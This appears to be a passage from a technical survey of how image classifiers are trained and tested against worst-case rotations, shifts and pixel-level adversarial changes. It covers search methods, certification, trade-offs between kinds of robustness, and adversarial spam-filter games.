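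It can also express properties that are not transformations of the input, such as the rule that an image labeled "dog" should also count as an "animal". Ma and colleagues report that their representations gave more accurate predictions than strong alternatives. Their training problem for a classifier is convex in the function f, but generally not in the coefficients that the program adjusts, so they use a separate, convex procedure to extract the representation.

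## Deep networks tested against the worst rotation or shift

A deep network's score is not linear in its weights, so the worst-case loss is no longer convex. For example, a network with two layers and one weight per layer has the score a·b·x. For the input 1 with label +1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a hinge loss of zero, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a loss of 1, where a convex loss would be at most zero. In practice, designers mostly train deep networks on randomly transformed copies of the training examples, and a search through the transformation set may still find mistakes.

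### Four ways to search

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size. Three numbers describe each transformation, and a tester can choose them in four ways:

- A random draw picks one transformation without looking at the network.
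- Worst of k draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values.
- A gradient search starts at a random transformation and repeatedly changes the three numbers in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

The grid had 31 angles and five values for each of the two shifts, which gives 775 versions of every image. This is feasible because there are only three parameters. Three more parameters with five values each would raise the number to 96,875, and no grid could cover all the ways of changing every pixel separately.

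Random draws find common mistakes quickly but not rare ones. If a tenth of the transformations make the network misclassify the input, ten draws include at least one of them with probability 0.65. If only one in a hundred does, the probability is 0.10.

Gradient search can fail to find the worst rotation even for a linear classifier. In the running example with weights (0.5, 0.1), the point (2, 0) has a hinge loss of 0.234 when rotated by −30 degrees, zero between 0 and 22.6 degrees, and 0.034 at +30 degrees. A search that starts at a negative angle reaches the worst case at −30 degrees. One that starts between 0 and 22.6 degrees stays there because the gradient is zero, and one that starts at a larger angle ends at +30 degrees. With a random start, the search fails half the time. For deep networks, Engstrom and colleagues' plots of the loss show many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas.

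### Random copies leave a large gap

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs of 1,000 kinds). Each network was trained in one of three ways: with the usual procedure, on random copies from the full transformation set, or with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies all 775 versions of it correctly.

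| Training | Unchanged | Random transformation | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, usual | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, random copies | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| MNIST, worst of 10 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, usual | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random copies | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet, usual | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random copies | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
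| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Training on randomly transformed copies nearly solves the problem on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it makes the network as accurate on randomly transformed photographs as on unchanged ones, so the network has learned the invariance by the average-case measure. But the grid search still finds at least one misclassified version of 41 percent of the photographs. The error on random transformations is 9 percent, which suggests that the network misclassifies about a fifth of the versions of these photographs on average. On ImageNet, training on random copies barely improves the worst case and lowers accuracy on unchanged photographs by ten percentage points.

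Combining a shift with a rotation lowers accuracy more than either does alone. The CIFAR-10 network trained on random copies correctly classified 79.0 percent of photographs under the worst shift, 76.3 percent under the worst rotation and 58.9 percent under the worst combination. Lost image content is not the main reason, since accuracy under the worst combination was still only 63.6 percent when a black border kept the whole photograph in the frame.

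A network's measured robustness depends on the search used to find the worst rotation or shift. The ImageNet network trained on random copies had an accuracy of 65.96 percent on the unchanged photographs and 66.05 percent after 200 steps of gradient search, so a tester who used only that search would have called it fully robust. Ten random draws lowered its accuracy to 50.6 percent, and the grid search lowered it to 32.9 percent.

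### Training on hard transformations

Worst-of-10 training brings back the search step of convex learning with invariances, but it tries ten random transformations instead of searching exactly. Each training step needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so Engstrom and colleagues estimate that training takes about six times as long. Searching the full grid at every step could make it take several hundred times as long.

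They also tried voting at classification time, where the network labels several random transformations of the new image and the most common label is used. Worst-of-10 training and voting together raised worst-case accuracy to 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet. Voting alone did not reliably help. For example, it lowered the worst-case accuracy of the ordinary MNIST network from 26.0 to 18.8 percent.

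Unlike the convex method, worst-of-10 training is not guaranteed to end close to the minimum, for two reasons. The loss is not convex in the network's weights, so training may settle at a poor solution, and the ten sampled transformations may not include the worst one. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel avoids the first problem but not the second.

An earlier method, described by Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues in *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (2016), used gradients to find hard transformations. It allowed six parameters, enough for any linear change of coordinates plus a shift. At each training step, with probability 0.3, it replaced the image with a harder version. To find that version, it used the image's tangent vectors to predict how each parameter would affect the loss, took a small step, and recomputed the tangent vectors at the new image. Five such steps reached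 the permitted limit.

Each step solves a linear program whose solution moves every parameter by the full step size in whichever direction raises the predicted loss. Tangent propagation uses tangent vectors only at the original image, whereas this search can follow the curve as it bends, although it may still end at a local maximum.

With 500 MNIST training images per digit, the test error was 1.84 percent without transformed copies, 1.58 percent with random ones and 1.03 percent with ones chosen to be hard. On Small-NORB, a set of pictures of three-dimensional objects, the errors were 6.80, 6.49 and 4.02 percent. The test images were unchanged, so these results show that training on hard copies lowers ordinary test error more than training on random ones, but not that the network withstands a search for the worst transformation. Fawzi and colleagues also measured how large a transformation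 was needed to change the network's answer. On MNIST, this measure was 1.62 without copies, 1.68 with random ones and 1.98 with hard ones.

### Adding a penalty on output change

Training on a hard copy pushes the network towards the correct label but does not require it to give the copy and the original the same output. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) added a penalty for any difference between the two outputs. This penalty is Abu-Mostafa's error for an invariance hint, and also the derivative-free version of tangent propagation. They either squared the difference or used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predicted class probabilities.

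The table shows the KL version's worst-case accuracy, in percent, on the same kind of grid for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Copies used in training | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, penalty | SVHN, no penalty | SVHN, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.3 | 73.5 | 82.6 | 90.7 |
| Worst of 10 | 71.2 | 77.5 | 90.4 | 92.7 |

Training with the penalty and one random copy did better than worst-of-10 training without the penalty, and took far less computation. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test images, so these results are slightly optimistic, but training with the penalty did better than training without it over a wide range of strengths. A later paper, *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022), also recommends combining worst-case copies with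 a penalty on the squared difference.

In these experiments, gradient search was too unreliable to measure robustness, but it supplied useful training examples. One CIFAR-10 network trained with it scored 89.9 percent against gradient search but 69.7 percent against the grid. When the program used five gradient steps to choose the training copies and also applied the penalty, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 78.9 percent, the highest in the main comparison.

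Even the grid gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because the worst angle may lie between two grid points. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with worst of 10, a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered the measured accuracy from 70.4 to 68.3 percent.

Yang and colleagues also compared the penalty with a network designed to respond consistently to quarter turns, reflections and shifts. Without rotated training images, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 16.9 percent, so handling quarter turns did not make it robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees. Training it with random rotations raised this to 71.6 percent, slightly below that of an ordinary network trained with random copies and the penalty.

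They also prove that robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent every invariant function, and images that fall into separate groups, with the same label distribution for every image in a group. The solution that minimises the worst-case loss is then invariant and also minimises the ordinary loss. Real training doesn't meet these conditions exactly. For example, if every image can be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the ranges for two differently tilted images can overlap, so the images don't form separate groups. On SVHN, where house numbers appear at various angles, training with the penalty and the worst of 10 transformed copies gave slightly higher accuracy on unchanged images than ordinary training did. On CIFAR-10, it lowered that accuracy from 92.1 to 90.4 percent.

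### Invariance as a constraint

The designer still has to choose the strength of the penalty. With SVMs and semidefinite programming machines, the designer instead states a requirement, and the solver finds the multiplier that enforces it. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2022) applied this idea to deep networks. Training minimises the ordinary loss, subject to a limit ε on the average loss over hard transformations. After each step, the program raises the multiplier on the transformed copies if their loss is above ε and lowers it if their loss is below.

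Because finding the worst transformation is hard, the program samples transformations with probability proportional to their loss. It starts with a random transformation and proposes another. It always accepts a proposal with a higher loss, and accepts one with a lower loss with probability equal to the new loss divided by the current loss. Sampling requires only forward passes, so the transformations need not be differentiable. In the running example with weights (0.5, 0), sampling exactly from this distribution gives an average hinge loss of 0.081, between 0.045 for the average case and 0.134 for the worst case. The experiments used only two proposals per image, so their samples stayed closer to uniform.

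Hounie and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 97.85 percent accuracy on unchanged test images, compared with 97.46 percent for an earlier method that draws transformations from a fixed distribution. They did not report a search for the worst-case transformation. In a convex problem, finding the right multiplier normally solves the constrained problem exactly. For deep networks, they can bound the gap between the constrained problem and the multiplier problem, but their alternating updates may end at weights that are far from optimal or violate the constraint. A version that stores the weights from every step and chooses among them at random has a stronger guarantee, but it is impractical for a large network.

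### Shifts in current vision models

Vision transformers, which now dominate image recognition, divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) shows on ImageNet that they are also sensitive to small shifts. Each image was moved by up to six pixels in each direction, and pixels pushed off one side reappeared on the other. An image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly at all 169 positions. Accuracy fell from 82.0 to 70.9 percent for XCiT-Small, a transformer with 26 million weights, and from 70.4 to 50.9 percent for the smaller XCiT-Nano.

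A single random shift changed XCiT-Small's prediction on 8.6 percent of images, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The worst-case loss was larger, at 11 percentage points, even though it counts only images that the model had classified correctly. An average over random shifts therefore understates the problem.

Part of the cause is aliasing. When a network reduces an image's resolution by, for example, keeping every second value, a one-pixel shift changes which values it keeps. Michaeli and Soudry remove fine detail before each reduction and use a form of attention (the operation that relates patches) whose result moves with the image. This returns to the oldest approach, building the invariance into the architecture. Their version of XCiT-Small scored 81.8 percent on unchanged images and 81.3 percent under the worst of the 169 shifts. With half-pixel steps over a smaller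 range, it scored 81.1 percent. Burges's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns shifts that blend neighbouring pixels, whereas Michaeli and Soudry's fractional shifts use an interpolation that preserves detail.

Training the new model took 487 hours on eight graphics processors instead of 69 hours. The model was nearly invariant to shifts that wrap around the edges. It was no longer nearly invariant when the shift moved part of the scene out of view, as a moving camera would, though it still did better than the other transformers in the test.

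Making a network robust to shifts doesn't necessarily make it robust to rotations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports a design change that greatly improved robustness to shifts but didn't significantly improve robustness to rotation or changes of size. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, has a similar weakness. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to mark which object each part of a photograph belongs to, and scored the overlap with the correct answer. The score was 0.762 for unchanged photographs, 0.760 after a wrap-around shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. The test used only one fixed rotation, so the worst-case score over a set of rotations that included it would be 0.456 or lower.

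For models that answer questions about images, the transformation set also depends on the question. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) rotates images by 30 degrees and notes that this can change the right answer to questions about where objects are. The designer would have to exclude rotation for such questions.

### Tangent vectors and the kinks in resampling

Researchers still use tangent vectors to predict which transformation will do the most damage. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, found that bilinear resampling, a common way of moving images, breaks the assumption that pixel values change smoothly. It draws straight lines between neighbouring pixel values, which leaves a kink at every original pixel. In a row with values 0, 1, 0, a shift of t pixels in either direction changes the middle value to 1 − |t|, which has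 no single slope at t = 0.

The combined effect of two transformations is then no longer the sum of their separate effects, even for tiny movements. Suppose a rotation moves this pixel 0.3 to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 to the left. Each alone lowers its value by 0.3, so adding the effects predicts a drop of 0.6, but together they leave the pixel where it was and its value unchanged. Simard and his colleagues avoided such kinks by blurring the image first.

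Bounja and Sakat's approximation includes the kinks. They tested it on 256 ImageNet-style photographs, applying 64 transformations to each, with shifts of at most 0.4 pixels. In 10.2 percent of cases, it wrongly predicted whether the network's answer would change, compared with 12.0 percent when they added the separate effects. Measuring the slope directly along each combined movement lowered the error to 10.0 percent but took more computation.

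With one rotation and two shifts, the approximation's worst case is always in a finite list of candidates, so the program can find it exactly. On CIFAR-10, transformations chosen this way changed 51 predictions, compared with 41 for those chosen by adding separate effects. The search is exact only for the approximation, and Bounja and Sakat do not claim a guarantee for the network itself.

### Certifying every angle

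Certification methods do give such a guarantee. Like semidefinite programming machines, they aim for a correct answer at every value of a parameter, but they usually check a trained network instead of imposing the requirement during training. The basic approach is to test the network on a grid of parameter values and bound how fast its score can change between them.

In the running example with weights (0.5, 0.5), the score changes by at most 1.366 per radian over the permitted rotations. Suppose a program divides the 60-degree range into six equal intervals and checks the middle of each. The lowest score it finds is 0.484, at −25 degrees. Every permitted angle is within 5 degrees of a checked one, so the score can be at most 0.119 lower than at the nearest checked angle. The score is therefore at least 0.364 throughout the range, close to the true minimum of 0.366. With a single interval,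 the guaranteed minimum would be only 0.285.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to pixels. Its program, Super-DeepG, comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. For each small range of angles, Super-DeepG finds two straight lines that enclose each pixel's value throughout the range. A second program carries these limits through the network. The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class.

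The network correctly classified 98 of the first 100 MNIST test images without rotation, and the program certified all 98 for every angle up to 30 degrees in either direction, taking 0.4 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65 of the 74 correctly classified photographs for rotations of up to 10 degrees. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it certified 18 percent of photographs for rotations of up to 5 degrees, with a network that had no special training for rotations.

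Certification gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, because an image can lack a certificate even when no harmful rotation exists. When Cohen and colleagues used 6-degree ranges on MNIST instead of 1-degree ranges, the program certified only 86 images. The other 12 were also safe, but the bounds on their pixel values were too loose to prove it.

Faster hardware and better formulas have greatly reduced the time certification takes. With the same settings on CIFAR-10, the earlier DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per photograph and Super-DeepG took 7.6. But the certified networks are still much less accurate than the best networks. A TinyImageNet network trained specifically for certification classified 26.0 percent of unrotated photographs correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 13.0 percent for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

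## How a known transformation set differs from an optimizing adversary

The grid searches and certificates for deep networks cover rotations and shifts that someone specified in advance. An optimizing adversary is an opponent who picks the change that harms a given classifier most, within the opponent's own limits, and who may pick a different one after the designer retrains. The two problems have the same mathematical form. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define a classifier's adversarial error rate as

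mean over examples of [ maximum of ℓ(f(x + r), y) over all r in S ]

Here ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and x + r is the altered input. This is the worst-case objective with a different loss, and S can include small changes to every pixel as well as rotations and shifts. Adversarial training searches for the worst r and then trains on the altered input, as worst-of-10 training does with rotations. The two settings differ in what S contains, how it is chosen, and what the adversary can do after training.

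### Five questions about each method

In the table, slope penalties include tangent propagation and the invariant hyperplane. The last two rows are adversarial training against small pixel changes and a game in which a spammer is penalized for every change to a message.

| Method | Average or maximum? | Who chooses the changes? | Do they keep the true label? | Is the worst one found exactly? | Does the opponent react to retraining? |
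|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalties | Average | Designer names directions | Near the original | No search | No opponent |
| Random copies | Average | Designer sets a range and a distribution | If the range is right | No search | No opponent |
| Virtual support vectors | Neither; a margin at chosen copies | Designer lists the copies | Designer can inspect each copy | Only among the copies | No opponent |
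| Semidefinite programming | Maximum | Designer picks a curve and a limit | If the limit is right | Yes, on an approximate curve with one parameter | Within the set |
| Convex learning with invariances | Maximum | Designer supplies a set and a search | If the set is right; it may depend on the label | Yes, if the search is exact | Within the set |
| Worst of 10 | Approximate maximum | Designer sets a range | If the range is right | No | Within the set |
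| Pixel-level adversarial training | Approximate maximum | Researcher limits the size of the change | If the limit is small enough | Not for deep networks | Within the limit |
| Game with a spammer | Result after the spammer's best reply | Spammer, given costs | Yes, spam stays spam | Yes, within the model | Yes, within the model |

The table has no row for invariant kernels and architectures because an exactly invariant classifier has the same loss on every member of the set, so the average loss over the set equals the maximum.

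The worst-case methods recompute the maximum whenever the weights change, so training already assumes an opponent who sees the current classifier and picks the most harmful change in the set. Retraining gives this opponent no advantage, but a real opponent can still try a change outside the set.

A designer must know something about digits to declare small rotations harmless, but a pixel limit requires only the belief that tiny changes don't matter. Researchers can therefore use the same kind of limit for digits, photographs and road signs.

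Searching for the worst pixel change within a limit can be as unreliable as searching for the worst rotation. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against three kinds of pixel change, using gradients to find the worst ones. The network learned to flatten its loss around the training images, so gradients no longer led the search to the worst changes. Attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50 percent.

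### Equal distances in different directions

The running example shows how much the choice of set matters. With weights (0.577, 0), the point (2, 0) scores 1.155, and its score stays at or above 1 under any rotation of up to 30 degrees. The largest permitted rotation moves the point by 1.035. An adversary who can move it that far in any direction would push it straight towards the boundary, to (0.965, 0), and reduce the score to 0.557. The point is still classified correctly, but its score has fallen by 0.598, compared with at most 0.155 under rotation. If the adversary can rotate the point by 30 degrees before pushing it, the score drops to 0.402.

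The first weight has to rise to 1.037 to keep the score at 1 after any push of length 1.035. This is possible because the push is shorter than the distance to the boundary.

Longer movements reverse the comparison. A rotation of 75 degrees moves (2, 0) by 2.44, and weights (1.932, 0) still give it a score of 1. No classifier can label both training points correctly under every push of that length, because the points are only 4 apart and an opponent could move both to the origin, where they would need opposite labels. A transformation set limited to harmless directions can therefore include larger changes than a set that covers every direction.

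Rotating a point in the plane moves it along one of two independent directions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the six tangent vectors Simard and colleagues used span at most six of those 784 dimensions. A network with zero slope along all six can have any slope along the other 778. On average, less than 1 percent of a randomly chosen direction's squared length lies within the span of those six.

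An adversary chooses the most harmful change it can, which in an image with many pixels has a much larger effect than a random change. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 weights, one per pixel, each 0.01 or −0.01, and no pixel may change by more than 0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in its harmful direction lowers the score by 0.784. If the directions are random, the score typically changes by 0.028, 28 times less. Training with random noise, which amounts to a penalty on the squared slopes, therefore exposes the classifier to few of the changes an adversary would choose.

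### Invariance carries mistakes along

Perfect invariance doesn't make pixel attacks any harder. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for this. Suppose f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x, where T is a transformation that only rearranges pixels, such as a quarter turn or a mirror reflection. If adding a change a to x fools the classifier, then applying T to the altered image gives Tx + Ta. The classifier gives it the same wrong answer, and Ta is no larger than a. Every successful attack on the original image thus has an equally small counterpart on the transformed one, and vice versa. The largest share of images that an opponent can get misclassified is therefore the same for original and transformed images.

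Real networks behave similarly when they have learned invariance from transformed copies. In an experiment reported in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), an attack changed test images by up to 16/255 of the brightness range per pixel to make a network choose a particular wrong label. When the altered images went through the random transformations used in training, the network kept the wrong label about 95 percent of the time. A second attack produced images that rarely fool other networks, and about 86 percent of those reverted to the correct label when transformed the same way. Transforming a suspicious image is therefore a poor test for ordinary attacks, because the network has learned to give the transformed copy the same answer.

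*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) divides any small change into a part along the directions of a symmetry and a part at right angles to them. It concludes that networks with built-in symmetry respond smoothly to the first part and remain sensitive to the second. Its theorem describes one effect as much larger than the other but doesn't quantify the difference, so it gives a tendency rather than a bound.

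The advantage of building in a known set of transformations can shrink for changes that only resemble members of the set. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tests versions of the shift-resistant transformer that Michaeli and Soudry built. The strict version has no information about where each patch lies in the image, while some relaxed versions keep that information. Of the shifts tested, the mathematical guarantee covers only those that wrap around the image. Under the worst of these, the strict version was clearly more robust. The gap was much smaller when the shift cropped the image or blended neighbouring pixels.

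### Training for one kind of robustness and testing the other

Robustness to rotations does not necessarily make a network robust to pixel changes, and several experiments measure whether it reduces that robustness. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against pixel changes of up to 4/255, or against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. They tested robustness to the rotations and shifts with a full grid search.

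The network trained on pixel changes classified 71.0 percent of images correctly under the worst pixel change but only about 9 percent under the worst rotation and shift. The network trained on rotations and shifts classified about 83 percent correctly under the worst rotation and shift but 0.0 percent under the worst pixel change.

A third network, trained on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image, classified 65.7 percent of images correctly against an opponent who could choose either attack. If the two goals had not conflicted, 71.0 percent would have been possible, so combining them lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. That loss is small compared with the failure of each specialised network on the other attack.

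Covering two sets does not, however, cover their combinations. When the opponent could combine a reduced rotation with a reduced pixel change, accuracy fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent, and on MNIST it fell from 83.8 to 62.6 percent. Training on the combinations only partly solves this. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that its best network, trained on all the attacks in alternation, fell short of specialised networks in every setting but one.

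Kamath and colleagues studied random rotations of up to 180 degrees, so their rotation results are averages. For the pixel attack, they used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit, here 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks in percent.

| Training | Unchanged images | Random rotation | Pixel attack |
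|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 92.9 | 34.0 | 0.1 |
| Rotated copies | 85.0 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| Pixel attack | 80.1 | 33.1 | 44.9 |
| Pixel attack on rotated copies | 54.6 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| Pixel attack first, rotated copies afterwards | 85.5 | 84.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotated copies first, then both, made gradually harder | 66.6 | 63.0 | 37.2 |

Retraining the network on rotated copies removed all its learned robustness to pixel changes. A designer who adds a new transformation to an existing system should therefore also repeat the old tests.

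The usual network already has almost no accuracy at this pixel limit, so the table cannot show whether training on rotated copies makes it more vulnerable. Kamath and colleagues tested smaller limits and found that it does. As the range of rotations in training widened, the attack changed a larger share of predictions and the images lay closer to the decision boundary.

The last row improves on plain joint training in all three columns, using the same kind of network and the same two attacks. Part of the loss from joint training therefore came from failing to find good weights, which better training can fix. The remaining gap might be unavoidable or might shrink with further improvements.

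Both groups also proved that conflicts of this kind must occur in some artificial problems. In the problem that Kamath and colleagues use, one feature gives the right label with probability p, and small pixel changes can't reverse it. Many weaker features are more informative together, but an opponent can override them, and a rotation rearranges them. If a classifier is correct on a share a of the inputs under attack, its accuracy under random rotation is at most

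(1 − a) · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.8, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 80 percent accurate on both measures. The theorem shows that no classifier can exceed 80 percent on both. For example, a classifier with 95 percent accuracy under rotation can have at most 76 percent under attack. The two measures conflict only above a level that depends on the problem, and nobody knows that level for photographs.

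In Tramèr and Boneh's version, the opponent can also move the strong feature to one of N positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak ones. A classifier must rely on that feature to resist pixel changes but ignore it to resist the movement. As N grows, the lowest possible average error over the two attacks approaches one half, the error rate of random guessing.

### Later evidence that symmetry can help

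Wang and colleagues report the opposite effect from Kamath and colleagues. They put layers with built-in rotation and scale symmetry into convolutional networks, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a ten-layer network made entirely of these layers kept 65.0 percent accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01. Their best designs also did better than ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-100.

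That limit is less than a third of the 8/255 in the table above. The benefit also depended heavily on the design. Two of the four mixed designs, which combine symmetric and ordinary layers, had almost no accuracy under larger attacks. On images already damaged by noise, blur or the like, the ordinary network averaged 7.3 percent at the 0.01 limit. One symmetric design averaged 13.6 percent, but the other three averaged about 3 percent. At 0.03, all five networks averaged less than 1 percent.

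The two studies also changed different things. Wang and colleagues changed the layers, whereas Kamath and colleagues measured a decline caused by training on ever larger rotations, which also occurred in networks with symmetric layers. Built-in symmetry may therefore smooth a network's response to very small changes, but the evidence doesn't support using it in place of adversarial training. Its benefit is clearer against the transformations it was designed for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding that networks with rotational symmetry are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks. It also proposes using a model of how images vary to generate hard training examples, which would bring known transformations directly into adversarial training.

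### Classifiers that ignore too much

A transformation set can also be too large. If it includes changes that alter the true label, a classifier that ignores all of them will misclassify some inputs. Designers of rotation sets know this risk because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The risk is harder to see with pixel limits, because no single picture shows everything that a limit of 0.4 per pixel permits.

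*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argued that training against pixel changes could make classifiers vulnerable in a new way, because an attacker could change what an image shows without changing the classifier's prediction. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 40 human judges.

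Their program used known transformations to build the attack. To turn an 8 into a 3, it took 3s from the dataset, applied small rotations and shifts that don't change the digit, and picked the result closest to the 8. It then moved the 8's pixels towards that image as far as the limit allowed. The team also altered 50 images by hand. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of the judges agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

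One of the classifiers tested came with a mathematical proof that it gives the original label to at least 87 percent of the test images, whatever an opponent does within that limit. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label to 96 and agreed with the judges on 63. On the handmade images, it agreed with the judges 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but the set it covers includes images that people read as a different digit from the original.

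Classifiers that were more robust to pixel changes generally did worse on these images. When a change within a limit of 0.3 had altered the judges' label, an ordinary network agreed with the new label in 33 percent of cases, while a network trained to resist changes within that limit never did. There were few such images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but every robust classifier in the comparison did worse than the ordinary one.

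Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple distance measure can avoid the problem in general. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different label. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labeled example, so constructing the measure is as hard as the original task.

If the transformation set for each training image contained every image with the same true label, checking membership would already classify every image. A usable set must therefore leave out many changes that preserve the label. The designer includes the few that are easy to describe and certain to preserve it, and accepts that the classifier may fail on others.

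Known transformations can also reduce excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an opponent that slightly rotated and shifted each digit before changing its pixels. These networks agreed with the judges more often than networks trained against pixel changes alone. If an 8 is altered to look like a 3, a network that has seen 3s in many positions is less likely to still classify it as an 8. The transformations were only a partial remedy, because networks trained with large pixel limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

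### A spammer who pays for every change

Spam filtering lies between the two problems. The designer can list edits that spammers are known to make, but spammers also check their results and try something else. Teo and colleagues chose spam as a test with this in mind and cited earlier work that treats the spammer as a player in a game.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observes that nearly all methods of learning from data assume that the data do not depend on what the analyst does. Spam, fraud and computer intrusion violate this assumption, and a filter's performance can fall quickly once it is in use. The usual answer was to rebuild the filter by hand each time. Dalvi and colleagues instead compute the filter that does best when the spammer makes the best possible reply. In their experiments, this filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one and adjust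 automatically as the spammer's edits changed, within the limits of their model. A later paper with the same main title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), describes the same behaviour in fraud, where criminals who learn that a very large transaction attracts attention switch to many small ones.

Costs determine which edits are worth making. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, use a simple version in which each unit of change to a feature has a fixed cost, and the total cost is the sum. In an earlier example, a spam email contained one word three times and another once. The filter's weights for these words, 0.333 and 1, withstand the deletion of either word and give the email a score of 2. Suppose the filter also gives a negative weight to "meeting", which is common in legitimate mail but absent from this email. Deleting a copy of a spam word costs the spammer 0.5, because it weakens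 the message, and adding a copy of "meeting" costs 0.1. Getting the email delivered is worth 1.

| Weight of "meeting" | Spammer's cheapest way past the filter | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Add 5 copies of "meeting" | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | Delete the second spam word and add 11 copies of "meeting" | 1.6 |

With the first filter, the spammer gains 0.5 by making a change that a transformation set limited to deletion and rescaling doesn't include. If the designer retrains the filter and reduces the weight to −0.1, the spammer's best way to evade it is a different change, which would leave the spammer worse off than if the message were blocked. Retraining therefore deters this spammer, although evasion remains possible. The retrained filter also recognises legitimate mail less well.

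This spammer can make any edit that costs less than 1 and no others, so the costs determine which changes are allowed, as the transformation set does elsewhere. Unlike the opponent in the worst-case objective, the spammer stops at the lowest-cost edit that gets past the filter. Assuming the worst case for every email can therefore make a filter too cautious. This may partly explain why the invariance loss did worse than models with a separate objective for the spammer in most of the comparisons by Brückner and colleagues.

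However, a game requires more knowledge than a set does, because the designer has to estimate the spammer's costs, gains and knowledge. Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic for Dalvi and colleagues to assume that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, and instead study how an opponent could learn about a filter. A game can also miss an edit that nobody foresaw. For example, if the features are word counts, the model doesn't cover a message sent as a picture.

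The guarantee from a fixed set of transformations holds against opponents who adapt within the set, because it does not depend on their goals, knowledge or costs. If the worst-case loss on a training email is below 1, no edit in the set gets that email past the filter, even if the spammer has a copy of the weights and unlimited time to study them. The guarantee fails only if the spammer can make edits outside the set or if the search during training missed the worst edit in it. The game's solution, by contrast, is no longer optimal if the estimated costs are wrong.

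The guarantee is most useful when something prevents the opponent from going outside the transformation set, so that it doesn't depend on the designer's foresight. For example, a web form that accepts at most 200 characters limits every sender, even those who have studied the filter, but no similar limit stops a spammer from adding "meeting" to an email.
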